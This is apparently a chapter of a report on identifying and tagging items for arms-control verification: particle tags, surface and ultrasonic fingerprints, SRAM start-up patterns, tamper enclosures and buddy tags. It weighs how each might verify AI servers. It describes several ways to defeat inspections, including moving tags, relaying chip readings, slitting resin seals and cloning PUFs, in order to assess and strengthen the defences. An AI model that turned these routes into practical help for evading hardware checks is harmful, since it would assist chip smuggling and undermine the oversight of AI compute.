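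BDM also designed seals of its own. The Secure Loop Inspectable Tag/Seal, or SLITS, was a cord of tough synthetic fibres whose ends met inside a clear block of epoxy and hematite. The Idaho laboratory tried to open it undetected and had not succeeded when the contract ended. However, an inspector had to see and feel the whole loop to judge whether anyone had spliced it. BDM's other design, PTILS, used an instrument that sent light pulses around a fibre loop to find splices, so the inspector needed access only to the block. A loop seal also needs something to pass through, such as a hasp or a handle.

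In June 1991 SLITS came first in a scoring exercise against the particle tag, an ultrasonic method, and an early version of PTILS. This is weak evidence, because BDM had invented SLITS, and eleven BDM employees and one Defense Nuclear Agency officer set the weights. They also ranked low cost last among 25 criteria. That made sense for a few hundred missiles, but a company with thousands of servers would probably rank it higher.

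START excluded electronic identification chips almost from the beginning, because the treaty's constraints ruled out active tags and intelligence agencies worried that a chip might gather data covertly. Chips were cheap and quick to read, so BDM still considered them promising for agreements covering large numbers of less valuable items. Livermore had designed a chip called Cornerstone, with encryption and a sensor that could detect a movement of less than 10 micrometres, but it was not yet in production when BDM reviewed it. Commercial chips were made for inventory control and had little or no tamper detection.

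The main weakness of chip tags was their attachment to the item. A chip's data may survive a move to another item, whereas peeling off a particle tag damages the pattern that identifies it. An attacker might also read the data electronically and copy it to a second chip. Attachment is much less of a problem when the chip is itself the item to be identified, as with an AI processor that has its own key.

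### Reading without touching

The particle tag's standard reader has to dock to a flat frame, which doesn't suit curved surfaces such as uranium hexafluoride cylinders, and some facility owners won't let an inspector's equipment touch the item. Smartt and colleagues built a hand-held reader that works from about 10 centimetres away. Software compares the live picture with the stored one and shows the operator how to correct the position and tilt. When the alignment is close enough, the camera takes about 100 frames in just over a second while three lamps flash in turn, and the software keeps the sharpest.

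A handheld reader has to tolerate more error because the user's hand shakes. It uses broader beams and a wider lens, and it can measure a crystal's tilt only to within about 6 degrees, compared with 1.7 for the docking reader. In their earlier paper, Smartt and colleagues acknowledged that the docking reader can detect smaller orientation errors in a possible counterfeit. They proposed compensating with extra information, such as grain shapes or special particles that reflect only certain colours. The 2014 reader uses ordinary hematite and a sharper camera.

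Smartt and colleagues made what they call a very rough estimate of the two readers' relative security. The hand-held reader's wider optics pick up about 12 times as many crystals per picture, which cancels the loss from its looser tilt. Its sharper camera measures each crystal's outline at 25 points instead of 16 and locates its centre about twice as precisely. Multiplying those two gains gives the hand-held reader a score about three times higher.

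That score measures confidence that a tag's image is unique, which may differ from how hard the tag is to forge. Suppose a forger's process sets each crystal to within 4 degrees of its proper tilt. The docking reader should reject most of those crystals and the hand-held one should accept them, however many appear in the image. Extra crystals give the forger more work but don't require more precision. Smartt and colleagues also set the pass mark arbitrarily at 5 percent of matching features. The only wrong tag they presented was another genuine one, so the experiment shows that the reader can tell two tags apart, but not how it would do against a deliberate copy.

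### Who has tried to forge one

Tolk wrote in 1992 that nobody had demonstrated a practical way to copy a properly designed particle tag, and that the technology had undergone extensive adversarial analysis, in which specialists try to defeat it. Hill and colleagues say that Livermore carried out an extensive analysis of this kind. Livermore was a good choice of attacker because its own STAR seal was competing with the tag for the same job. But neither source describes what Livermore tried, how long it took or what equipment it used, whereas Johnston and Warner published times and costs for the seals they defeated.

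Other results from the programme are reported just as briefly. Hill and colleagues give the Idaho laboratory's conclusion on SLITS in one sentence. Los Alamos spent 18 months attacking the Cornerstone chip, but BDM had to write its own assessment without seeing the results. Withholding details of an attack is reasonable while a tag might still go into service, but an outside buyer then has to rely on the developers' word. The published error rates don't measure resistance to attack. From the 1990 trial, BDM predicted that the reader would accept a wrong tag about twice in 100 million comparisons, but that figure covers only accidental resemblance between genuine tags.

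Whatever Livermore found also applies only to the materials it tested. Merkle and colleagues wanted to replace the ultraviolet-cured resin with a two-part epoxy that sets on its own in about five minutes. They concluded that this would require a significant new study as part of a formal vulnerability assessment, because all the earlier security work had been on the old resin. A company that mixed its own version for servers would be in the same position. It would also have no published figure for the cost of copying a tag to compare with the $11,000 or so that a smuggler might spend on one baseboard.

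## Choosing an intrinsic fingerprint

An attacker could have detached several of the treaty programme's tags and put them on something else. An intrinsic fingerprint avoids this because the item has no separate tag to detach. Manufacturers never control every detail of what they make. Fibres settle at random in a sheet of paper, grains grow at random in steel, and no two transistors on a chip come out exactly alike. If an instrument can measure such a feature with nearly the same result each time, the feature can identify the item. The inspector measures a chosen spot at enrolment and again on every later visit.

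An attacker could move this identity only by moving the material itself, which is sometimes easy. If an inspector enrolled the surface of a server's chassis, the company could sell the processors, keep the chassis and pass every check. The fingerprint should therefore come from the part that matters, which in an AI server is the processor.

Some tags fall between applied and intrinsic. Langlois (2021), in *Magnetic Smart Tag (MaST) for Unique Identification*, describes an array of tiny magnetic resonators that a manufacturer could build into the wall of a nuclear fuel container. An attacker would struggle to remove the array. But the designer chooses the pattern of resonators, and Bauder held that anyone with the same technology can duplicate a designed pattern. Langlois hopes that a proprietary alloy and randomly varied coatings will prevent duplication.

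### Surfaces read with light

In 2005 Russell Cowburn and other British physicists showed that ordinary paper has a usable fingerprint. As Dumé (2005) reports in *Surfaces have built-in "fingerprints"*, they swept a focused laser over a sheet, recorded the light reflected at four angles, and turned the fluctuations into a string of 1s and 0s. Sheets from the same pack gave different strings, and the method also worked on plastic cards and cardboard packaging. They could still identify a sheet after crumpling it, soaking it, baking it at 180 degrees Celsius and scrubbing it with abrasives.

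Clarkson, Weyrich and colleagues did something similar with an office scanner in *Fingerprinting Blank Paper Using Commodity Scanners* (2009). A scanner's lamp lights the page from one side, so a slope in the paper's surface that faces the lamp looks slightly brighter than one that faces away. If the user turns the sheet around and scans it again, the bright and dark slopes change places. Subtracting one scan from the other removes most of what doesn't depend on slope. Four scans, a quarter turn apart, give the slope in both directions at every point.

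Their software then picks 100 small patches and compares each with 32 random templates. For each comparison it records only whether the patch resembles the template or its opposite, which gives 3,200 bits. They scanned five sheets five times each, then repeated the test after treating the sheets roughly.

| Comparison | Average number of differing bits, out of 3,200 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same sheet, handled normally | 99 | 3.1% |
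| Same sheet after scribbling on it | 286 | 8.9% |
| Same sheet after printing text on it | 562 | 17.6% |
| Same sheet after soaking, drying and ironing | 570 | 17.8% |
| Different sheets | 1,600 | 50% |

Two unrelated strings of random bits agree in half their positions on average, so scans of different sheets should differ in about 50 percent of their bits. With normal handling, scans of the same sheet differed by at most 177 bits, and scans of different sheets differed by at least 1,490. Clarkson and colleagues estimated the chance of an error at 1 in 10<sup>148</sup> by fitting bell curves to the results from five sheets, so their estimate is a poor guide to how often errors would occur among millions of sheets. Like the error rates for the particle tag, it also excludes deliberate forgery.

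The sources disagree about whether surface features can be forged. Cowburn told Dumé that not even the inventors could crack the system, because no known manufacturing process copies surface imperfections precisely enough. *Forgery* (2005), the *Nature* article that announced the method, calls the code "virtually impossible to modify controllably". Bauder, however, held that any surface feature can be duplicated.

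A forger needs only to get enough of the bits right, not to copy the whole surface. Clarkson and colleagues thought the most economical way to do this was to print tiny dots on another sheet. Their office printer placed dots very accurately, but its smallest dot was 1/240 of an inch wide, and each dot changed the slopes around it in ways they couldn't control. They left open whether a forger who held the original and knew which patches the software would check could succeed. They also mentioned lithography and photographic methods, which they expected to be expensive and to need special equipment. That would put off someone forging concert tickets, but a smuggler who could spend $11,000 on a circuit board might well consider these methods.

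An inspector can make forgery harder by enrolling a large area and choosing which patches to check at random during the visit, so that the forger has to reproduce the whole area. This only works if the inspector brings the scanner, since the holder's scanner could return a stored image of the original.

A more industrial example comes from nuclear safeguards, where enrichment plants receive uranium hexafluoride in large steel cylinders. The World Nuclear Transport Institute's standard *UF6 Cylinder Numbering* (2026) explains that transport rules already require a metal nameplate with the owner and serial number, but that the industry has had no standard format for that number. Anyone with a metal stamp can copy a nameplate.

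*Laser based Monitoring of UF6 cylinders* (2009) describes a system, called L2IS, that identifies the cylinders by the fine structure of their steel surfaces. Inspectors use a portable laser scanner to enrol the cylinders that the plant intends to use over the coming months. A second scanner, fixed in a corridor, then identifies each cylinder as it passes, with no inspector present, while video cameras record the corridor. The system therefore covers the time between visits, when a plant could otherwise swap a cylinder and swap it back. Ruggeri, Boström and colleagues (2011) report in *Automatic laser-based identification for UF6 cylinders* that the system was on trial in a working facility. They evaluated it on several years of data, including a full year of field testing, and report that the fingerprint survives extreme environmental conditions. Both accounts come from the system's developers.

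### Internal structure read with sound

An attacker can polish a surface or print on it, but would find it much harder to alter the inside of a solid part. Pacific Northwest Laboratories relied on this in its ultrasonic intrinsic tag, developed from 1989 for missiles with bodies made of fibre and resin. A scanner sends pulses of ultrasound into the material, and each boundary between fibre and resin, or other change in the material, reflects a little of the pulse. Hill and colleagues describe a prototype that scanned a patch two inches square and recorded 10,000 echoes of 256 points each, about 2.5 million values. The software then compared slices at chosen depths with the same slices from the reference reading.

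BDM tested the prototype in the summer of 1991 on one-foot squares of fibreglass-epoxy and graphite-epoxy from an American missile manufacturer. After the last trial, its analysts found an error in the software that located the start of each echo, and they had to reprocess five of the nine trials. The final analysis gave a very low probability of false acceptance. The probability of false rejection, where the scanner rejects the correct item, was higher than BDM wanted.

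The main cause was the position of the scanner. Echoes from neighbouring fibres overlap, and they strengthen or cancel each other depending on where the scanner sits. If the inspector puts the scanner back slightly to one side, it records a different pattern from the same piece of material. The effect was worst on fibreglass-epoxy. BDM exposed the samples to harsh conditions but not the scanner, which the laboratory had not built to withstand them. Nobody knew how stable the fingerprint would be over long periods. Pacific Northwest itself recommended putting the equipment on hold or archiving it, and the Defense Nuclear Agency dropped its plans for an industrial version.

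False rejection is a serious problem under a treaty because it amounts to accusing the other side of swapping a missile. If a scanner often rejects genuine items, inspectors will also learn to explain failures away, and they could then dismiss a real substitution.

The laboratory went on to test an improved version of the method, described by Good, Simpkins and colleagues (2003) in *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Nuclear Disarmament*, on training copies of the B61, an American nuclear bomb. The copies were accurate but contained no explosive or nuclear material. To deal with the position problem, the team built an aluminium frame that fitted against the bomb's lifting lugs and was meant to put the reader back within half a millimetre. The frame fitted only five of the six copies because the sixth had an irregularity in its surface.

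The software scored each comparison. Two perfect readings of the same spot would score 0, readings of different items would score about 1, and any score below 0.6 counted as a match. In the first trial, the operator had to identify a trainer whose label was covered. He named the right one, but two of the four comparisons with that trainer scored 0.622 and 0.697 and so failed. A threshold of 0.75 would have counted both as matches and still rejected the closest wrong trainer, which scored 0.790, but the team knew this only afterwards. The trainers had also stayed in their places since the operator first read them, so he might have guessed from their positions.

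The next day, staff at Pantex, the Texas nuclear weapons plant where the trial took place, chose a trainer, covered its label and moved it about 20 metres away, out of sight of the others. The operator identified it correctly. The right trainer scored 0.313 and 0.469, and no wrong one scored below 0.969. Good and colleagues count this as ten correct decisions out of ten, but all ten came from comparing a single reading of one bomb with ten stored files, so the result is closer to one successful identification. The reference readings were only a day old. An aluminium test plate kept matching its reference for over nine months, which shows that the instrument was stable, but a bomb's fingerprint might still change over that time.

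Repeat readings of most of the trainers differed by 0.3 to 0.4, compared with the instrument's usual 0.1 or so. The team couldn't explain this and suggested examining the frame as a possible contributor. On a training copy of a different warhead, the W56, they lifted the reader off, put it back and got scores of 0.034 or less.

The reader also needs a layer of gel to carry sound into the item. The team acknowledged concern about putting a foreign substance on a weapon and recommended a nuclear safety study before anyone used the method on a real one. An owner of AI servers would probably object to the gel too.

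Good, Tanner and colleagues (2016), in *Ultrasonic Intrinsic Tagging for Unique Item Identification*, made the fingerprint much easier to read. The old reader moved an ultrasonic probe mechanically across the patch, and the operator had trouble holding it steady. The new one used a phased array, which has many small ultrasonic elements and no moving parts, like those in medical scanners. It took a reading in less than a second, 98 percent faster than before, and the operator could hold it in one hand. The team used it to sort five stainless steel specimens by fingerprint alone. They say the method suits alloys, ceramics and composites, but five specimens are too few to show how often it would confuse two items in a large stock.

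Los Alamos developed another method, acoustic resonance spectroscopy, which measures the whole object instead of a small patch. A solid object vibrates most strongly at its natural frequencies. One transducer, which could be an audio speaker, vibrates the object at frequencies from low to high, and another picks up the vibrations. Hill and colleagues report that BDM analysed a simple computer model, took laboratory readings of missile motor materials, and then took field readings of Minuteman II and III stages and some complete missiles. BDM thought the method had potential but wanted better repeatability and a better way to compare readings.

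Resonance depends on an object's shape, mass and stiffness, so the inspector doesn't have to find one exact patch. The method is probably also sensitive to changes inside the object, which would help to expose an empty dummy. But a legitimate repair could change the reading too, and on a server, even replacing a fan or adding a memory module might do so.

### The start-up pattern of a memory chip

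Silicon chips vary too, and a chip can measure some of its own variation. The best-known method uses static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory built into most processors. Each cell stores one bit using two small circuits that hold each other in opposite states. When the power comes on, the cell has no stored value, and tiny differences between the circuits' transistors usually determine which value it takes. Most cells therefore start with the same value every time, but the few that are almost perfectly balanced vary from one start to the next.

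The pattern of 1s and 0s across thousands of cells is a physical unclonable function, or PUF. To use it as an identity, the manufacturer or another trusted party switches the chip on at enrolment and reads the pattern before any software writes to the memory. It then computes error-correction data and stores that with the chip or in a registry. At each later start, the chip reads the pattern again and uses the stored data to correct any bits that changed, which recovers the original pattern exactly. A hash function, which is a one-way calculation, then turns the pattern into a short key. The chip can use this key to answer an inspector's questions like any other device identity key, but nobody has to store it in fuses because the chip rebuilds it each time.

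The repair must be exact because a single wrong bit would produce a completely different key. Clarkson and colleagues use the same technique for paper, following a scheme by Juels and Wattenberg. For example, suppose the original pattern is 101 and the enroller randomly picks 111 from two codewords, 000 and 111. The enroller then compares the pattern with the codeword bit by bit, writes 0 where they agree and 1 where they differ, and stores the result, 010.

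Later the chip starts with one wrong bit and reads 111. Comparing 111 with the stored 010 in the same way gives 101. The codeword must have been 000 or 111, so the software takes the majority bit and corrects 101 to 111. Comparing the corrected 111 with the stored 010 gives the original pattern, 101.

The stored data reveals part of the pattern. An attacker who sees 010 knows that the pattern is either 010 or 101, so only one of its three bits is still secret. If the pattern has *N* bits and the code has 2<sup>*k*</sup> codewords, the stored data reveals *N* − *k* bits. For their 3,200-bit paper fingerprints, Clarkson and colleagues found that a code with *k* = 1,000 verified every sheet under ideal conditions. To verify 95 percent of sheets under harsher treatment, they needed *k* = 300, which leaves at most 300 secret bits instead of 1,000. Chip designers face the same tradeoff, because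 a code that can repair more change leaves less of the pattern secret. Bits that aren't fully random reduce the number of secret bits further.

Heat and age both change the pattern. Transistors behave differently when hot, so a chip that starts warm will have more wrong bits than one that starts at its enrolment temperature. Ageing is slower but can be worse. A cell that holds its preferred value for a long time wears out the transistor that produced that preference and becomes less predictable. AI processors run hot for years, so a designer should age some sample chips artificially and measure the errors before choosing an error-correcting code.

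Some graphics processors have a start-up fingerprint, although they were not designed to provide one and have no special circuits for it. In 2015 Van Aubel, Bernstein and Niederhagen looked for usable patterns in ordinary PC components. They found none in several parts, including registers in the main processor, but did find them in the shared memory of Nvidia graphics processors. Those were consumer products from more than a decade ago, and the result does not show that anyone could read such a fingerprint on a current AI accelerator.

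The word "unclonable" is also too strong. Researchers have physically cloned an SRAM fingerprint in a laboratory by reading one chip's start-up pattern and then altering another chip's circuits until it started with the same pattern. This required specialised equipment for modifying individual transistors. It would be an expensive way to smuggle one server, but designers have to treat an SRAM PUF as costly rather than impossible to copy. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that mechanisms built into AI chips may have to resist physical attacks by states, which could afford such a laboratory.

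According to *Stopping Counterfeits with Physics* (2026), a summary by the industry association SEMI, Bertrand Cambou of the company High Entropy Security warned in a talk at the semiconductor trade event SEMICON West 2025 that attackers can sometimes replicate or approximate SRAM PUFs by measuring them closely. He proposed an additional "liveness" test. A real chip's fingerprint varies slightly between readings and drifts over time, and he suggested training AI models to tell this natural variation from the output of a simulated or cloned device.

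The summary gives no test results, and the idea would probably work better against some attacks than others. A dummy that replays one recorded pattern would be easy to catch because its output would never vary. An attacker who had kept the original for months could measure how often each cell flips and program the dummy to match. A physical clone would be harder still to catch because it is a real memory chip with its own noise, so the test would have to show that the wrong cells were noisy.

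### What could identify an AI accelerator

Cambou claims more broadly that fingerprinting needs no new circuits, because the silicon itself identifies the chip. This would be useful for AI accelerators already in data centres, since nobody can add a security module to a finished chip. The candidate fingerprints are the surface of the chip's package, the circuit board and the start-up pattern of the memory. The evidence for each comes mostly from other kinds of object.

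The package surface is the cheapest to read. Tests on paper, plastic cards and steel cylinders suggest almost any rough surface would work, but none used a chip package. In a working server, a heat sink or cold plate usually covers the package. An inspector would have to shut the machine down, remove the cooler and clean off the thermal paste, and repeated cleaning might wear away the texture. Printing text over a sheet of paper changed less than a fifth of the bits in its fingerprint, so a package might tolerate some wear too. A bigger problem is that many processors have a metal lid that a skilled technician can remove. If the fingerprint comes from the lid, an attacker can transfer the tag by putting a genuine lid on a different chip.

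Circuit boards are easier to reach, and a reader could be aligned to their edges and screw holes. Most are made of glass fibre and epoxy, the kind of material on which BDM found the ultrasonic scanner most sensitive to position. The holder would also have to allow gel on the board, unless the inspector used an optical reader. Heat makes a board expand and can warp it, so the inspector should let it cool before taking a reading. However, a match identifies only the board, and a technician can remove its processors. In the New Jersey warehouse, a board fingerprint would have identified the relabelled baseboards but would not have tracked a processor moved to another board.

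Only the start-up pattern identifies the silicon itself. Unlike the other two, it requires power, a connection, and access to the memory before the chip's software clears it. In practice the inspector would need the manufacturer's help to read the pattern, and preferably to enrol it at the factory. The holder could also relay a reading from another chip, because the signal reaches the inspector through cables and software that the holder may control.

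Combining a surface reading with an electrical one would make that harder. Inspectors could use their own equipment to photograph a patch of the board under angled light and then query the board's chip. A dummy that relayed the electrical answers would still need the right board, and a genuine board with a different processor would fail the electrical test. An attacker could still put a dummy processor on the genuine board and relay answers from the original chip, so inspectors would also have to make sure that only the reader was connected to the board.

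## Fixing the identity to the item, or keeping it beside the item

Suppose that in January the inspector had used a reflective particle tag instead of a numbered label, but had made it on a small steel plate screwed to the server's chassis. The company couldn't copy the tag, but it could unscrew the plate and attach it to the duplicate. The crystals would keep their positions and tilts in the resin, so the June reading would match the reference reading as well as it would have on the original.

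### Making the adhesive part of the pattern

Tolk would ideally have a random pattern built into the item's own material, but this isn't always practical when the other party makes the item, or when the item already exists, like a server in a rack. He rates a tag almost as highly if its adhesive is part of the random pattern, as in the particle tag, where the same resin grips the surface and holds the crystals. A printed label has its pattern and glue on separate layers, so an attacker can dissolve the glue and keep the pattern. To remove a particle tag, an attacker has to pull on the pattern itself, and the resin should grip the surface so well that it breaks into small pieces. He would then have to reassemble the pieces on the other item with every crystal close to its original tilt.

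The resin must also be viscous enough to keep the crystals from sinking before it hardens, and stable enough to keep them from shifting afterwards. A clear overcoat can make transfer harder. Tolk adds that if inspectors may remove some tags at random and analyse them at home, the threat of that analysis will deter most attacks.

A tag that breaks when disturbed can also serve as a seal. If the inspector spreads the resin across the join between the lid and the chassis, anyone who lifts the lid breaks the pattern. Merkle and colleagues were exploring such uses in 2010. A careful attacker would probably slit the resin along the join with a thin blade, then open and reclose the lid. Each half of the pattern would survive, so software that scored the halves separately might pass both. The software should also check that the halves have kept their relative positions. Merkle and colleagues were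 still developing software to distinguish a scratch or dent on an intact tag from a cut or a missing piece.

### How well the resin holds

The same team measured how firmly the original ultraviolet-cured resin stuck to seven surfaces: aluminium, stainless steel, painted metal, Lexan plastic, an electronic ceramic, new circuit board and microchips. After cleaning each surface with light abrasion and alcohol, they measured the force needed to pull an embedded plunger out of a thin layer of the cured resin, averaging five pulls for each surface.

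The resin generally held better on organic surfaces, but Merkle and colleagues attributed most of the variation to the cured resin itself. The historical mixture, with 72 percent hematite, had the lowest pull strength at room temperature but the most consistent results. The plot of its results at different temperatures stops at 2.5 pounds per square inch, while the plot comparing it with plain resin and lighter mixtures extends to 16. One likely reason for the weakness is that the crystals shade the resin beneath them from the lamp, so it hardens only partly. Adding crystals gives a forger more to reproduce but probably weakens the tag.

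If the plunger test applied to a whole tag, a patch of three square inches would come away under a pull of less than 7.5 pounds. Accidental damage would then be likely, but transfer wouldn't necessarily be easy. Tolk wants the tag to crumble before it detaches from the surface, but a single pull strength doesn't show whether the resin or its bond would fail first.

Merkle and colleagues came closer to an answer when they tested the two-part epoxy they were considering as a replacement. They glued metal plugs to discs of each material with the epoxy and pulled them apart. The samples usually broke inside the epoxy, including those on circuit board, so the bond was stronger than the tag. The exception was painted steel at −50 degrees Celsius, where the paint failed. An attacker might be able to chill a painted chassis until the paint failed, then lift the tag off whole with the paint as its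 backing. An inspector should therefore strip the paint before applying a tag.

The epoxy's measured strengths were 100 to 1,000 times higher than the older resin's, but Merkle and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of measurements directly, because they had not yet run the plunger test on the epoxy.

Heat complicates the use of such a tag on an AI processor. The original resin has a glass transition at 50 degrees Celsius, the temperature at which a hard polymer starts to turn rubbery, and a processor under load commonly runs hotter than that. The historical mixture held somewhat better at 71 degrees than at room temperature, though the results varied, so heat alone should not make a tag fall off. But the tests were short pulls, and a tag on a server would have to last for years. Softened resin might let the crystals drift, which would make a genuine tag fail its check, or let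 an attacker work a blade underneath and lift the tag in one piece.

The tag also can't sit between the processor and its heat sink. Merkle and colleagues' crystals average 0.18 millimetres across, so a tag containing them would have to be at least about 0.2 millimetres thick. If it conducts heat at half a watt per metre per degree, a plausible value for a filled resin, a 700-watt processor passing its heat through 25 square centimetres of it would run about 110 degrees hotter.

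A better place for the patch is the edge of the package, with the resin running down onto the circuit board. The patch would then tag both parts and seal the joint between them, and it would break if someone desoldered the processor. Merkle and colleagues tested chips and circuit boards separately, not a patch that bridges the two. A package and a board expand by different amounts when heated, so repeated heating might crack the patch with no attacker involved. Anyone planning to use such a patch should first run tagged boards through thousands of heating cycles.

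### Enclosures that generate the key

A designer can make a device's secret key depend on an intact enclosure instead of sticking an identity to the outside. This approach comes from hardware security modules, which are computers that store and use cryptographic keys for organisations such as banks. Older modules have a mesh of fine conductors around the electronics. A circuit continuously measures the mesh's resistance and erases the keys if someone cuts through the mesh. The circuit needs power even in storage, so the module carries a battery.

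Newer designs do without the battery by using the mesh as a physical unclonable function. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (2022) explains that manufacturing variation gives each mesh slightly different capacitances, which measure how much charge neighbouring electrodes store. When the device starts, it measures these capacitances and derives a key from them, which it uses to decrypt its other secrets. Drilling or cutting the mesh changes the capacitances, so the device derives the wrong key and the secrets stay encrypted.

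If one of those secrets is the device's identity key, the identity depends on the enclosure. An attacker who moves the board into a new enclosure gets different capacitances and can't recover the identity key. Putting the old enclosure on a different board helps him only if he can refit it without changing the capacitances and also copy the encrypted data.

*Secure Physical Enclosures from Covers with Tamper-Resistance* (2019) applies the idea to circuit boards with several chips, which can't rely on a single piece of silicon for protection as a smartcard does. *Ensuring physical security of multiple-chip embedded systems on a PCB* describes the cover as a flexible printed circuit of a standard commercial type with a fine mesh of electrodes. A unit underneath first checks for broken or short-circuited electrodes. If it finds none, it measures the capacitances and uses them to derive the key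 that decrypts and authenticates the system's data. The team collected statistics on 115 covers, attacked some physically and put the design through environmental tests.

A related design replaces the mesh with a glitter coating, which a camera photographs from inside. In drilling tests, even a hole from a 0.1-millimetre bit could produce the wrong response.

Designers find it hard to make an enclosure both sensitive to attack and tolerant of its surroundings. Suppose changes in temperature alter up to 30 bits in a 1,000-bit response, and a very thin drill hole alters 20. An error-correcting code that can correct 30 errors will also correct the 20 caused by the hole, so the device will recover the right key even with a probe inside it. A code that corrects fewer than 20 errors would detect the hole but lock the owner out on a hot day, which would be expensive if the device were an AI server.

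The key also has to be in the electronics while the device is running, so an attacker may try to scan the registers that hold it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers such enclosures for AI chips, suggests arranging them so that an attacker would have to destroy the PUF before reaching the registers or signal wires. It also describes enclosures that measure how radio waves behave inside them, but says detection tests on the prototype had used only metallic probes.

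These enclosures would suit new equipment better than servers already in use, because the manufacturer has to design the board, cover and key storage together. A cover over an AI processor would also have to let out hundreds of watts of heat. Pipes or metal plates would probably have to pass through the mesh to do this, and an attacker could start at any of those openings.

### Keeping the tag beside the item

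Some owners will not accept any attached tag or modified enclosure. *Buddy Tag's Motion Sensing and Analysis Subsystem* (Jordan, 1991) lists the objections to tagging missiles. Inspectors would need direct access to a major part of each missile, which is difficult when the missile is in a silo or a sealed canister. The owner might fear that a tag would interfere with the missile or help someone target it. If inspectors saw the same tag at several sites, they could also learn how the owner moves its missiles and which ones go in for repair.

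Sandia's answer was the buddy tag, a sealed box that the owner keeps near the item without attaching it. Jordan expected it to be about the size of a briefcase. The tag shows whether anyone has moved it since a particular moment, but it doesn't meet the usual requirement that nobody can move a tag from one item to another.

DeLand, Glaser and colleagues (2017), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, adapted the method to warheads. It works as follows:

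1. The inspecting country makes one tag for each permitted item and hands them all to the host country. The host distributes them so that every site has as many tags as items. When an item moves to another site, a tag goes with it, though it need not be the same tag each time.
2. The inspecting country announces an inspection of one site, perhaps 24 to 48 hours ahead. Traffic in and out of the site stops, and the host switches on the tags there within a short time limit. From then on, each tag's motion sensor registers whether anyone moves it.
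3. The inspectors arrive and check that each tag is genuine, that nobody has opened its case and that its light shows no movement. DeLand and colleagues propose a reflective particle tag on each case as proof that it is genuine.
4. The inspectors count the items by sight, without touching them, and compare the total with the number of tags.

Suppose a treaty permits 100 warheads and the host has 101, with 60 at site A and 41 at site B. It has only 100 tags, so it puts 60 at A and 40 at B. Inspectors who visit A find nothing wrong, but inspectors who visit B find 41 warheads and 40 tags. That is a violation, and they don't need to know which warhead is the extra one. If they visit one of the two sites at random, they have a 50% chance of finding the violation, and the chance falls as the number of sites grows.

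The host will naturally try to correct the numbers once it learns that the inspectors have chosen B.

| What the host might try | What should expose it |
|---|---|
| Bring a spare tag from site A | The tag's motion sensor |
| Make a 41st tag for site B | The particle tag and the sealed case |
| Drive the extra warhead away | Monitoring of the gates, or satellite pictures taken just before the announcement |
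| Hide the warhead elsewhere on the site | A search of other spaces large enough to hold one |
| Keep it at a secret site from the start | Nothing in the tag system |

The last row applies to every tagging scheme, because inspectors can't check tags at a site they don't know about. But a host that hid warheads at such a site would need separate storage, maintenance and guards for them, which other intelligence might detect.

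The number of tags also affects how much the host reveals. Brotz, DeLand and colleagues (2015), in *Buddy Tag CONOPS and Requirements*, set this number equal to the treaty limit. Under a limit of 100, a country with 90 warheads would hold ten spare tags and could prove that it was within the limit without declaring its exact total.

### Sensing a stealthy move

The motion sensor has to detect someone moving a tag very gently, without raising an alarm each time a lorry passes. Jordan used three quartz accelerometers at right angles to one another. Her software integrates each signal twice, which turns acceleration into distance, and keeps only changes that last between about 1 and 100 seconds. This removes slower changes, such as the pull of gravity and the sensors' drift with temperature. The software then combines the three results into one number and raises an alarm if that number crosses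 a threshold.

Jordan reports that the sensor could detect accelerations of 10 micro-*g*, or ten millionths of the acceleration due to gravity. At that acceleration, a box starting from rest would move about 18 centimetres in the first minute. She recorded a lorry loaded to 60,000 pounds going over a speed bump four feet from the sensor, and a locomotive passing 12 feet away at 45 miles per hour. In both cases, the processed signal from a 10 micro-*g* movement was clearly distinguishable. Tapping on the case had little effect, but trying to shift it slightly set off the alarm at once.

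Jordan thought that not even a government could move the box while keeping its acceleration down to 10 micro-*g*. A real journey includes bumps, bends and hills, and no vehicle could keep them all below the threshold. Distance alone wouldn't stop an attacker, since a box that accelerated at 10 micro-*g* for half the journey and slowed down at the same rate for the other half would cover 300 kilometres in about 31 hours. Such a steady acceleration might even be slow enough for the software to filter out.

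### The Sandia and Princeton prototype

DeLand and colleagues built their version in a project budgeted at $150,000. It uses a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, and a commercial motion sensor with accelerometers and gyroscopes. The box shows a yellow light until the required period has passed, then green if nobody has moved it, or red if somebody has. The batteries last a little over 24 hours, which is too short for a 48-hour notice period.

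The team required an alarm if the box moved more than one metre and no alarm if it moved less than 0.75 metres. DeLand and colleagues call these distances arbitrary and say more testing is needed to establish how often the sensor gives false alarms or misses a real movement. Glaser (2021), in *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions*, describes first tests against industrial noise and says the team still had to test lower-frequency noise and find the smallest acceleration the tag could detect. The project also moved away from distance limits because reviewers thought acceleration limits would be more robust.

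One reviewer noted that the software must use rotation as well as straight-line movement. Otherwise, the host could push the box a little, turn it around and push it again in the same direction. The sensor would record the second push as a move back towards the start, and the total would be almost zero. Another suggestion was to add a satellite positioning receiver, which costs under $20 and is accurate to about 2.5 metres, because the host would have to bring a tag many kilometres from another site. But satellite signals are weak inside buildings, and an attacker can fake them.

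The reviewers also said that the tag's effectiveness depends completely on its tamper protection and its unique identifier. The team had not done a vulnerability analysis, so the prototype shows that the parts work together but not that they could withstand a determined host. Later work, reported in *Verifying Deep Reductions in the Nuclear Arsenals* (2020), used a simpler computer and an accelerometer free of export controls, and tested the sensor indoors and outdoors.

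Cost is another obstacle. *A Fresh Look at the Buddy-Tag Concept* (Glaser, DeLand and colleagues, 2016) lists the motion sensor at $8,600, and DeLand and colleagues say the custom aluminium case cost about as much. A treaty might need several thousand tags.

The most serious gap is that the tag doesn't identify the item beside it. The host can replace a real warhead with a mock-up and keep the real one elsewhere, and the numbers will still match. Glaser and colleagues acknowledge that the basic method doesn't catch this substitution. DeLand and colleagues suggest sealing the containers, or measuring a random sample to confirm that the items are warheads. Both make inspections more intrusive, which buddy tags were meant to avoid.

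### Buddy tags for servers

No published trial seems to cover AI servers, so any judgement about them has to be inferred from the work on missiles and warheads. The method could suit an agreement capping how many servers a company may hold, if the company refused to have anything glued to them. The company could keep each data centre's tags in a locked room on site. The servers could keep computing during the freeze, because only deliveries and removals would have to stop.

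The same method would do little against smuggling, where the concern is missing servers rather than extra ones. If Company-1 had held a buddy tag for every server it bought, it could have kept all the tags in its rented warehouse next to the replicas. Every tag would have been genuine and unmoved, and the total would have matched.

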